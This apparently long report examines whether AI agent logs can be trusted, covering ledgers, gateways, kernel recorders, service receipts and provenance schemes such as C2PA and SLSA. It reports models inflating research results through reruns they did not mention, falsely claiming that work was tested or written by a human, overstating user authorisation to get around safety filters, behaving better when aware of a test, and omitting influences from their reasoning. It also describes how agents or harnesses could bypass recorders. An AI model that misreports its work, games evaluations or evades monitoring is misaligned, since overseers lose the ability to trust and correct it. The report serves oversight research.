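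The comparison raised no false alarms in 84 clean logs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, even if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because they used only three harnesses and fourteen tasks. The researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, and there the comparison raised no false alarms in another 56 clean logs and found 52 of 56 alterations. The count of 52 depends on a correction the researchers made to the scoring method after the fact, because the planned script couldn't read one harness's exported database properly and found only three of its eight omissions.

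An operator that applies this method to an unfamiliar log format will probably get results closer to the held-out test at first, with many false alarms until someone writes the right exemptions. Each exemption also creates a place where a false entry can escape notice. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed a failed test to a passed one in a final tool output, which the rules exempted. The researchers also had a model try to write false entries that would get past the rules, and they closed the loophole it found.

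The method has low overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger used 2.8 times as much storage as the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step. The researchers estimate that storing only the necessary content would take 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

### When the model gets the false result too

A harness could defeat a record of model traffic by giving the model the same false information that it puts in the log. The researchers built such a case by modifying a harness called mini-SWE-agent. When a test failed, the modified harness replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The false result then went through the proxy, so the ledger's copy of the traffic matched the log.

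The recorder on the environment side exposed the change. When a program ends, it returns an exit code, a number that indicates whether it succeeded. The test program had returned a failure code, which contradicted the passing result in the log. This check flagged all 11 runs with a failed test to disguise and none of 14 ordinary runs.

In most of these runs the agent still fixed the software, and only two ended with the fault present and a false pass recorded. Sonnet correctly reported that the fault remained in both when it read only the log, but wrongly reported both as fixed when it also read the ledger. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a second record can mislead a reader if it only repeats a falsehood from the first.

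An exit code is also very limited evidence. It can show that a test failed, but not that a harness changed a number in a successful program's output. If that output was the last of the run, it never went back to the model, and neither part of the ledger would contain the original text.

### Who controls the ledger

*Hearsay* assumes an honest operator and an untrusted harness. That suits an operator who wants to check purchased software or catch faults like SWE-agent's. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route from the harness except the proxy and gave the two recorders separate database accounts. These measures prevented the harness from bypassing the ledger or writing entries in the other recorder's name.

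A client in dispute with the operator, however, could not treat a ledger kept by the operator's team as independent, because Zhao's model puts the agent and the team that runs it on the same side. The operator could rewrite the ledger and the log to agree with each other. Dai and colleagues accept this limit and say the ledger is only a consistency check unless there is a copy outside the operator's control.

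The model's provider may have such a copy. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored version of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, all of which also matched. These copies cover only what passed between the harness and the model. If the harness had given the model a false test result, the provider's copy would contain the same false result.

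The experiments were also narrow. All fourteen tasks involved fixing software, no run lasted more than seven minutes, and one team operated everything. Longer tasks would produce more log formats, interruptions and unusual cases for the rules to handle.

The office agent raises a further difficulty because its important actions take effect on other machines. A ledger like this one would show the model's request to email a document to press@example.net, and might show that the harness had started a program to send it. Only the records of the mail systems that handled the message would show whether it reached anyone.

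## Can records kept by other parties fill the gaps?

An agent's action usually passes through several systems besides the harness, and each could keep its own record. When the office agent emails a document, the model's provider returns the model's request to send it, the server's operating system opens a network connection, and the firm's mail gateway accepts the message and delivers it. Here the gateway both relays the traffic and carries out the action, but for many tools an outside service carries out the action. A second record could therefore be kept in four places, by the model's provider, the operating system, the relay, or the service that carries out the action.

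| Recorder | What it records | What it misses | Who could corrupt it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every call sent through it | Calls that take another route | Whoever runs it, often the operator | A short delay, and a limit on calls per second if it saves each record first |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The reason for an action, and events on other machines | The machine's administrator | Up to 8% more running time in tests |
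| Model provider | What the model received and wrote | Whether a requested action ran, and calls to other models | The provider | Storage, and a copy of the conversation in outside hands |
| Receiving service | The request and what the service did | Actions that involve other services | The service | Under a millisecond of computing per call, plus the service's cooperation |

### Gateways and the routes around them

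A gateway can record an agent's calls without the agent's help. The design in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) needs only facts such as the time, tool, operation and outcome, and doesn't need to read prompts or contents. In *Governed MCP* (2026), whose gateway runs in the operating system's kernel, adding an entry to a hash chain took 0.73 microseconds, while a whole call took about 358 milliseconds if a language model also had to judge it. But the entries went into a ring buffer, which has a fixed size, so new entries eventually overwrite old ones.

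Saving every record to disk before the agent may act takes more time. In *No Decision Without a Record*, this step took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That is plenty for one office agent but might not be enough for a company that runs thousands.

The operator must also decide what happens when the recorder is down. The product in that study can refuse the call or, by default, let it run and leave a marker on the agent's machine. In tests with 17,810 calls and three kinds of fault, no call ran without a recorded permission when the product was set to refuse. An auditor should ask which setting the operator chose.

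Even a complete gateway log may not show who acted. In Zhao's example, the gateway recorded a fourth email under the agent's account, but a person could have used the same account. Zhao leaves open who sent that email and recommends that the gateway record which client program sends each message.

The larger problem is traffic that never reaches the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that its gateway governs only the tools routed through it. It suggests that the operator either put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, or keep passwords and keys away from the agent so that a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use. Redpanda, a data company, takes the second approach for model traffic. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that an agent without the model provider's key can't bypass the gateway. This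 is true only if the agent can't find another key or another model.

Rules in the operating system can be stricter. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a setup in which a confined program can reach the network only through the checkpoint. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the checkpoint, the tool fails with an error when it first tries to reach the network, instead of acting unrecorded. This covers all of the program's network traffic but not files, shared memory or messages to other programs on the same machine, so the agent could still save a document in a folder that some unconfined program uploads.

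### A requirement from 1972

No signature or hash can show that an agent had no way to bypass the recording. An auditor has to establish this by inspecting the network, accounts and permissions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with agents in finance, proves that its audit check reports a case as complete exactly when the records meet its requirements. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the recording code, so it no longer applies if one call takes another path.

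Computer scientists identified this requirement long before agents. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. The mechanism had to meet three conditions:

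- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell system of the time failed. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but mostly suspended this check while the operating system was running on the program's behalf. One could instead treat the operating system as the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely.

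In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder stated the second condition as a general principle, complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to agents and concludes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the mediator. The same conditions apply to a recorder that blocks nothing. If the agent can alter or avoid the recorder, or if nobody can tell whether the recorder works, the log is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

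Today's agents mostly fall short of Anderson's conditions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in agents that run on developers' machines. Eleven had a counterpart with essentially the same behaviour, and 65, most of them protections, had none. Written instructions to the model met none of Anderson's conditions, because the model may ignore them, other text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. Checks in ordinary code did better, but in the three coding agents tested they covered individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could go through another. The agents also kept their own audit records in files that their tools could change.

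Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and source code, since the experiments covered only 25 of the 116 mechanisms. Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox, which confines the whole agent from outside, meets all three conditions. That seems generous for the third condition, because many sandboxes rely on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), which has tens of millions of lines of code. By Anderson's standard, even a few hundred thousand instructions were too many.

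### Recording in the operating system

A harness's programs normally have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, whether or not the harness logs it. On Linux, an administrator can use a system called eBPF to load small programs that run whenever such an event occurs. These can record the event without any change to the agent.

Kernel events are hard to link to the agent's task. The kernel can record that process 1002 wrote a file, but not whether the agent was following a user's request or a planted instruction. *AgentSight* (2025) therefore records the agent's decrypted traffic with the model as well as the kernel events. It then matches the two using timing, which program started which, and similarities between the model's text and the action. A second language model interprets the result.

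This matching can fail when an action happens after a delay. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged a case in which an agent created a harmful scheduled task and then exited. An hour later, the system's scheduler ran the task. AgentSight's method could not connect that run to the agent, because the delay was too long for a match on timing and the agent had not started the scheduler.

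AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the program that acts on the reply. If that program starts another program or writes a file, the label passes to it, and then to any other program that opens the file. When the scheduler opened the task's files, it picked up the label, so an investigator could trace the action to the original exchange. The labels also linked two sessions in a second staged case, where one session left an instruction in a file and a later one followed it.

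AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8% to the running time on three tasks with Claude Code. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often its labels are wrong. A label can spread to programs that read a file but did nothing because of it, and it can also miss real links. Two successful cases that the researchers designed themselves are weak evidence of how often either error happens.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows labels through programs and files without reading the model's traffic. It reconstructed a prepared chain of events in all 30 runs of each configuration and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. An ordinary application log of the same work lacked the later steps. But Agent-Warden doesn't cover network connections or some ways of accessing files, and it can lose its labels when the machine restarts. It also links a parent program to whatever its child program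 did, even if the parent never used the result. It doesn't record prompts, so an auditor needs another source to find out why the agent acted.

All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the kernel. The operator's administrator can change the kernel or unload the recorder, so a client in dispute with the operator can't rely on the record alone. *Airlock* (2026) reduces this problem by running the recorder in an attested virtual machine outside the agent. The recorder logs each file request, the decision on it, and the basic details of every network connection, and anchors the log remotely. A client can then check which software wrote the log and whether anyone changed the log after anchoring, subject to the usual limits of attestation.

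### The model provider's copy

The model's provider may be the only outsider with the exact text the model received, including any planted instruction. For tx-23, the provider's copy could confirm that the model generated a request to send the document, but not that the email was sent.

The provider's record has a gap much like the gateway's. Dai and colleagues had to assume that the harness could reach the model only through their recorder. In ordinary use, a harness might send some requests to a second provider or run a model on the operator's own machines, and the first provider would have no record of that activity. A provider also isn't always neutral, since a dispute may be about whether its model misbehaved. And a firm with confidential clients may have asked the provider not to keep copies.

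### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service that receives an agent's call write the record. The service takes part in the event, and it often has no tie to the agent's operator. Figuera's protocol, Sello, distinguishes the operator from the agent's owner, the person or firm for whom the agent acts. It works as follows:

1. An issuer signs an authorisation token for the agent and includes the owner's public encryption key in it. If the agent or its operator swapped in another key, the signature would no longer be valid.
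2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the signature, then performs or refuses the action.
3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own key.
5. The service submits the receipt to a public Merkle-tree log whose checkpoints independent witnesses cosign. The log returns an inclusion proof.
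6. The owner later computes the token's hash, searches the log for receipts that carry it, checks each proof and signature, and decrypts the contents.

An operator that controls the agent and all its logs still can't forge a service's receipt without that service's key. If someone steals the key, the service can revoke it, and owners then reject any receipt that entered the log after the revocation. They use the time recorded by the log because the thief could put any date in the receipt.

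Sello needs little computation. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.281 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These figures exclude network delays because the tests used a mock log inside the same program. Figuera suggests that a service answer the agent first and publish the receipt in the background to avoid slowing the agent, but a crash between the two steps could leave an action without a receipt.

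Figuera acknowledges the protocol's limits. If an agent acts without calling any participating service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle. Designated services could issue regular "heartbeat" receipts so that a break would be noticeable, but the operator might block them. A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If the action should have involved several services, missing receipts from the others would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything.

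Searches may be incomplete as well. If the log holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses for reference, may not support searches by token hash without extra software. An owner could download the whole log, or search several logs that hold the same receipts. A log could also sign a statement that its results are complete, but Sello's first version doesn't support this.

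The most immediate limit is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May 2026. Services have to issue the receipts but gain little from doing so. Figuera thinks this might change through regulation or through payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts. The paper compares Sello with seven similar schemes and marks all seven as lacking signatures by the receiver. But it describes the server in one of them, Signet, as signing responses with its own key, so Sello may be less unusual in this respect than the comparison suggests.

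Sello would add little for the office agent Zhao describes. The agent's call goes to a mail gateway that the firm runs, so the firm's own system would sign the receipt. A receipt from an outside mail company would be much better evidence. But the firm, as the agent's owner, would still hold the decryption key, so its client could read the receipts only if the firm disclosed them. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts so that a second reader, such as a regulator, could also decrypt them, but has not built this.

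*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, would have the user's system, the agent and the service each keep records linked by a shared identifier. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. With linked records, an auditor could find the step at which the request changed. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to keep records, or of all the parties colluding.

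### What the extra records reveal

Every additional record is another place private information can leak from. The office agent's prompts may contain a client's documents, and both the model provider and a tool like AgentLoupe have access to that text.

Logging hashes instead of full records exposes much less information. Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats that let a public log hold only the hash of a conversation, while the conversation stays elsewhere under access controls. A hash reveals almost nothing about a long, unpredictable document, but it protects an email address poorly, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but an auditor then needs that value to compare records.

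Encryption allows the operator to disclose some entries and withhold others. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch of events from one master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events, and the auditor can't use them to derive the keys to any others. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, however, that key decrypts every event in the batch, 100 by default. The auditor should choose which three events to see, rather than the operator, and can do so because the tool's name and the time of each event remain unencrypted.

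Each Sello receipt publicly shows which service signed it and the hash of the agent's token, so anyone could count how often the holder of one token called each service without decrypting anything. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even an entry containing only a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Identifiers shared between entries can also expose the size of a task and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can join the records. Services then learn less about the user, but an investigation depends more on whoever holds the keys.

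Sello puts encrypted receipts in a public log, and its encryption, like its signatures, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right that such curves are weak, someone who copied the log could eventually read the receipts, and the owner could not withdraw them.

The simplest protection is to record less. Zhao recommends limiting a second record to the fields the audit needs, and restricting who can access it and how long it is kept. To check the firm's policy on attachments, the gateway would have to keep the sending program, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash. An auditor could compare these with the grants without opening any client documents.

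## Does verified provenance make what an agent says true?

Records from gateways, kernels and receiving services can confirm that an email left the firm. But much of an agent's log consists of the agent's own statements, which can be false even when recorded accurately, as in the flight-booking example. If the office agent writes that it compared its summary with the signed contract and that all the figures match, proof that the model wrote this adds no evidence that it made the comparison.

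The same gap exists when an agent explains its reasons or summarises a document, but an auditor has to test each kind of statement differently.

| Statement in the log | What verified provenance shows | What could show whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and they all passed" | The model wrote this at the end of the task | A separate record of the test program and its result |
| "I chose this supplier because it was cheapest" | The model gave this reason | Repeating the task with different prices |
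| "The contract allows either side to leave after 30 days" | The model wrote this about a contract | The contract, in the version the model received |

The second column assumes that the harness passed on the model's words unaltered, which the modified version of aider did not do.

### Reports of work done

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Fable's method brought no improvement, and Sol's brought 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch adjusted for the extra training time it needed, so an honest report would have been disappointing.

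Both write-ups reported inflated results. When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so enough repeats can make a useless method look effective. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

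According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. An auditor who checked them sentence by sentence might therefore have found little to correct. A complete record of the training runs would have been more useful, because the reruns would have stood out. The test covered only one research task, so it can't show how often agents inflate their results. Owen and Bye are also unsure how deliberate the behaviour was.

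Developers report similar problems in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, lists several examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In one, it said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it hadn't run that it had found a security issue. In a third, it tried to claim that its code came from a human in order to avoid a second review.

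Provenance could have exposed the third statement because it was a claim about where the code came from. If the firm had required human programmers to sign their code with keys that agents couldn't use, the missing signature would have contradicted the claim. A signature can't contradict a claim about testing in the same way.

Newer models seem to misreport less in some tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), which reviewed the 319-page card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower rate, an agent that wrote 200 such summaries a week would produce about nine dishonest ones, all as validly signed as the rest. The rate in ordinary work may be higher or lower than in the test.

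The trend is less clear for other kinds of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but more likely to follow an operator's standing instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. An auditor therefore needs the log to include those instructions as well as the agent's replies. Otherwise, a falsehood the operator requested looks like the agent's mistake.

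When Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, it also found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with some related misbehaviour, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Where the model overstated the user's authorisation, the log would contain an authentic record of a false statement. To check the statement, an auditor would have to look for the grant, as with tx-23.

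False reports can also mislead someone who is looking for them. In November, for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on tasks that give a model the chance to cheat. An automated grader flagged some of its solutions. After skimming the model's account of them, peralice thought the grader had a bug. peralice discovered that the account was false only by comparing it with the code, which contained slightly different numbers from the ones the model had stated. The differences materially changed what the code did. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

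### Explanations of reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they act or answer. This text may omit some influences on the decision, even though it looks like a record of why the agent did something.

In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. Among cases where adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25%, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The method is still useful because it tests whether something influenced an answer by adding or removing it, without relying on the model's own account.

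peralice used a similar method on Fable 5.2. In one task that tempted the model to take a shortcut, it did so in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who saw only the runs with the added line would form far too favourable a view of Fable 5.2, however well those runs were logged.

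Researchers can also look for influences in the numbers the model computes as it works. Anthropic reports in its June card that Mythos 5 often recognised that someone was testing or grading it, but did not always write this down. The internal evidence also indicated that the model was aware it was breaking rules during some reckless or destructive actions.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a larger figure for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% in Mythos 5.1. The model may have mentioned the test in its written reasoning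 in some of those transcripts, so 43% is not the share with hidden reasons. cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Some causes are even harder to find in a trace. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for developing competing AI systems, partly by rewriting prompts and using steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations as it runs. An agent steered this way could have blamed its poor work on a difficult task, and its reasoning and log might have contained nothing to contradict that. After criticism, Anthropic replaced these methods with a switch to another model.

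Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, recounts this episode while discussing users' more recent complaints that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects. He argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". He is right about motive, but the claim is a little too strong in general. If an agent names the file it deleted when it apologizes, an investigator can check that, even if the agent's stated reason is worthless.

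Written reasoning can also be valuable evidence. Without the transcripts, Epoch would have had more trouble showing that the two models knew their reruns would inflate the scores. Digital Applied reports that in one sabotage test of the June model, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught all the sabotage, but 9.2% went undetected if the model stopped narrating. An admission in a trace therefore deserves much more weight than the absence of one. That absence may become even weaker evidence, since Anthropic's September card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what its written thinking contains.

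Hashing a reasoning trace can therefore only show whether its words have changed. With an outside checkpoint, an operator can't replace Fable's remark about fishing with a more respectable reason after a dispute begins without being detected. A proof of inference could also show that a particular model generated the words. Neither the hash nor the proof shows that the words describe what produced the decision. If the model's provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the hash covers only that summary.

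There is still a good case for keeping traces. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves them out, so it would have preserved Fable's training runs but not Fable's remark about why it repeated those runs.

### Summaries of outside sources

Summaries are easier to check than reasons if somebody has kept the source. Suppose a contract requires 90 days' notice and the office agent's summary gives 30. If the log contains a hash of the contract, the auditor can confirm that the firm has produced the same document, then read it to find the error.

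For this to work, the log must identify the text that reached the model. A file name is not enough, because the harness may truncate a long document or the file may later change. A hash of a web page is little use if nobody saved the page. The agent may also never have received the source. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs, which means treating material it never received as if it had, but the card does not claim that the model never does this.

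In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Current models probably do better, but these errors occurred in answers to ordinary questions from the public, without an attacker or an unusual test.

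An agent can also leave a source out of its write-up. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Epoch had designed its test, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It got the highest score by partly re-creating SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that it had built on earlier work. Epoch found that Astra had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. A log of that search is better evidence of where the method came from than the signed write-up.

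Finally, an accurate summary of a false document repeats the falsehood. If publishers signed their documents, an agent could rely only on sources with verified provenance, but those sources could still be false. Camera makers and software developers already sign their output on a large scale, and their experience shows how much signing helps.

### What a content credential asserts

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for recording the history of images and other media. In its specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a camera would create such a record, which the public knows as a content credential:

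1. The camera writes a set of assertions, such as the camera's details, a thumbnail and hashes of the image.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key.
3. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.
4. A program called a validator later checks the signature, the hashes and the signer's certificate, and shows the result to a reader.

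The hashes reveal later changes to the image, but an assertion is only a statement made by the signer or drawn from information the software gathered. The specification says C2PA should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and in an earlier white paper, C2PA (2025) also rules out judging whether it is "true". A validator checks only that the data is well formed, unaltered, attached to the right file and signed by someone whose certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers.

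The word "authenticity" in the name of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) can mislead readers. C2PA's glossary defines it as a set of facts that a checker can verify as untampered, but in everyday use, an authentic photograph is one that shows what really happened. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues use the everyday sense in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) when they say that C2PA was never designed to establish authenticity, although some of its promoters have overstated what it does. A legitimate signer can sign a misleading assertion and the signature will still be valid, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out.

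Even the guarantee of integrity has exceptions. C2PA lets a device exclude parts of a file from the hash so that, for example, someone can later remove the location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded location data, so when Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its photographs, a C2PA-approved validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced time-stamps without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp.

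### The Nikon camera that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack exploited the camera's ability to combine a new exposure with an earlier picture on its memory card. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he took a picture with a second Z6 III that had no signing function, then moved the memory card to the first camera. The first camera signed the resulting image as its own.

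PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then made a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane with an AI image generator, converted it to Nikon's own file format and used the same camera function. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image.

A genuine Nikon camera signed the file, as the credential indicated, and Horshack didn't steal a key or forge a signature. The mistake was assuming that a picture inside the camera must have come through its lens. Similarly, when an agent's harness signs a summary of a contract, the signature can show that the text passed through the harness, but not that the agent read the contract.

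Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from obtaining certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Software developers face a related problem, because most programs include packages that other people wrote. Build provenance is a signed statement of which system built a package and from which source code. SLSA, the most common framework for it, has levels with increasingly strict requirements.

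On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of tools for web developers. All had valid build provenance. SLSA (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, before anyone had accepted it.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's official release process also used.
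3. When the release process next ran, it loaded the planted files. They extracted from its memory the token that proved its identity, and used the token to publish the packages.

The provenance correctly named TanStack's source code, its release process and the system that ran it. A customer who checked that each package came from the expected builder would have accepted all 84.

Press reports said the packages met SLSA Level 3, but npm, the public library for these packages, provides only Level 2 provenance. Level 3 requires the build system to prevent builds from affecting each other's caches or accessing signing keys. SLSA says a build system that met these requirements would have blocked this attack. That is a fair defence of Level 3, but a customer who saw "valid provenance" would have had to know the difference between the two levels.

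Better isolation doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the official source, because even a perfectly isolated builder would turn that source into a malicious package and sign an accurate statement about it. According to getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*, attackers used a compromised account to add code to two of Red Hat's repositories. Less than three hours later, 32 packages with password-stealing malware were available, all with valid provenance. The software company Harness describes a similar attack, ChainDrop, in which the provenance of some malicious packages also accurately identified the official process that had built them.

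SLSA recommends further checks for such cases. A customer can demand evidence that someone reviewed the source code, or use packages that an independent party has rebuilt from the same source on separate machines. In the TanStack attack, both release runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". Anyone watching for packages published by failed runs could have detected the attack within minutes. The useful evidence was a second record that didn't fit the first, as with the exit codes that exposed false test results in *Hearsay*.

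### How much accountability does provenance provide?

Supporters of provenance can accept these limits and still defend it, since neither C2PA nor SLSA is meant to guarantee truth. They argue that provenance narrows down who could have made a false statement, makes that party answerable, and lets everyone else stop trusting it. C2PA's white paper stresses that a credential attributes information to particular actors, which ordinary image metadata can't do.

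Level 2 provenance stops an outsider from passing off an impostor package as TanStack's, because the outsider can't produce provenance from TanStack's source. After the May attack, investigators could also use the provenance to identify which release process to examine. But that process belonged to the victim, and only further investigation could show that an outsider's code had been running in it. In the Nikon case, the credential correctly identified the camera's certificate, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect the camera's owner.

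Answerability worked better in Nikon's case. The company had vouched for the signatures, so it had a strong reason to respond, and it apologised and withdrew the certificates within weeks. But it also told honest customers that the credentials on their existing photographs were no longer valid as proof of provenance, although most of those photographs were presumably genuine. So neither a passed nor a failed check shows whether an image is true.

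Revocation was the weakest part of the defence. In September 2025 the usual C2PA validators did not check by default whether the issuer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack forced them to check, they rejected his images. Golaszewski and colleagues say Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November. When they tested the signed AI image months later, one approved validator, Adobe Inspect, still reported the signature as valid. Another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

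C2PA made this check optional to protect privacy, since a validator that queries a certificate's issuer may reveal what its user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but the C2PA specification forbids this. C2PA adopted some of their other suggestions in January 2026. For software, even prompt revocation has limited effect. Cancelling TanStack's stolen token could stop further releases, but it couldn't remove malware from machines that already had it.

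The strongest defence of provenance for an agent's statements is that it makes someone answerable for them. If a firm's office agent tells a client that it has checked a contract, a signed record prevents the firm from later denying that the agent said so. The firm then has a reason to check such statements before they go out, provided that clients sometimes check them too and can hold the firm responsible for false ones.

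Revocation is poorly suited to agents. It works best when a key has been stolen or a device has a known fault, because everyone can then reject signatures from a certain date onward. There is no such date for a model that usually reports its work accurately. If the firm revoked the agent's key after finding nine false summaries among 200, it would cast doubt on the 191 accurate ones, but if it left the key in place, the next false summary would still pass verification.

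## Do laws, standards and products mistake intact logs for good conduct?

Few people who rely on an agent's log will check its hashes. A customer is more likely to read that the log complies with a law or standard and assume that somebody has confirmed how the agent behaved. Laws and official standards don't support that assumption and rarely encourage it. Most of them cover log-keeping and the system's conduct separately. The overstatements are mainly in draft specifications, including their summaries of the law. People at technology companies wrote several of these drafts.

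### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The duties are in three provisions:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
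- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

These provisions mainly concern completeness, because they specify which kinds of events a system must be able to record. They don't explicitly require a hash chain, a signature, an outside checkpoint or a second recorder. A firm could apparently comply by keeping its logs in an ordinary database table that its own administrator can edit. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but it focuses on attacks by unauthorised third parties, and an operator that edits its own log is not a third party.

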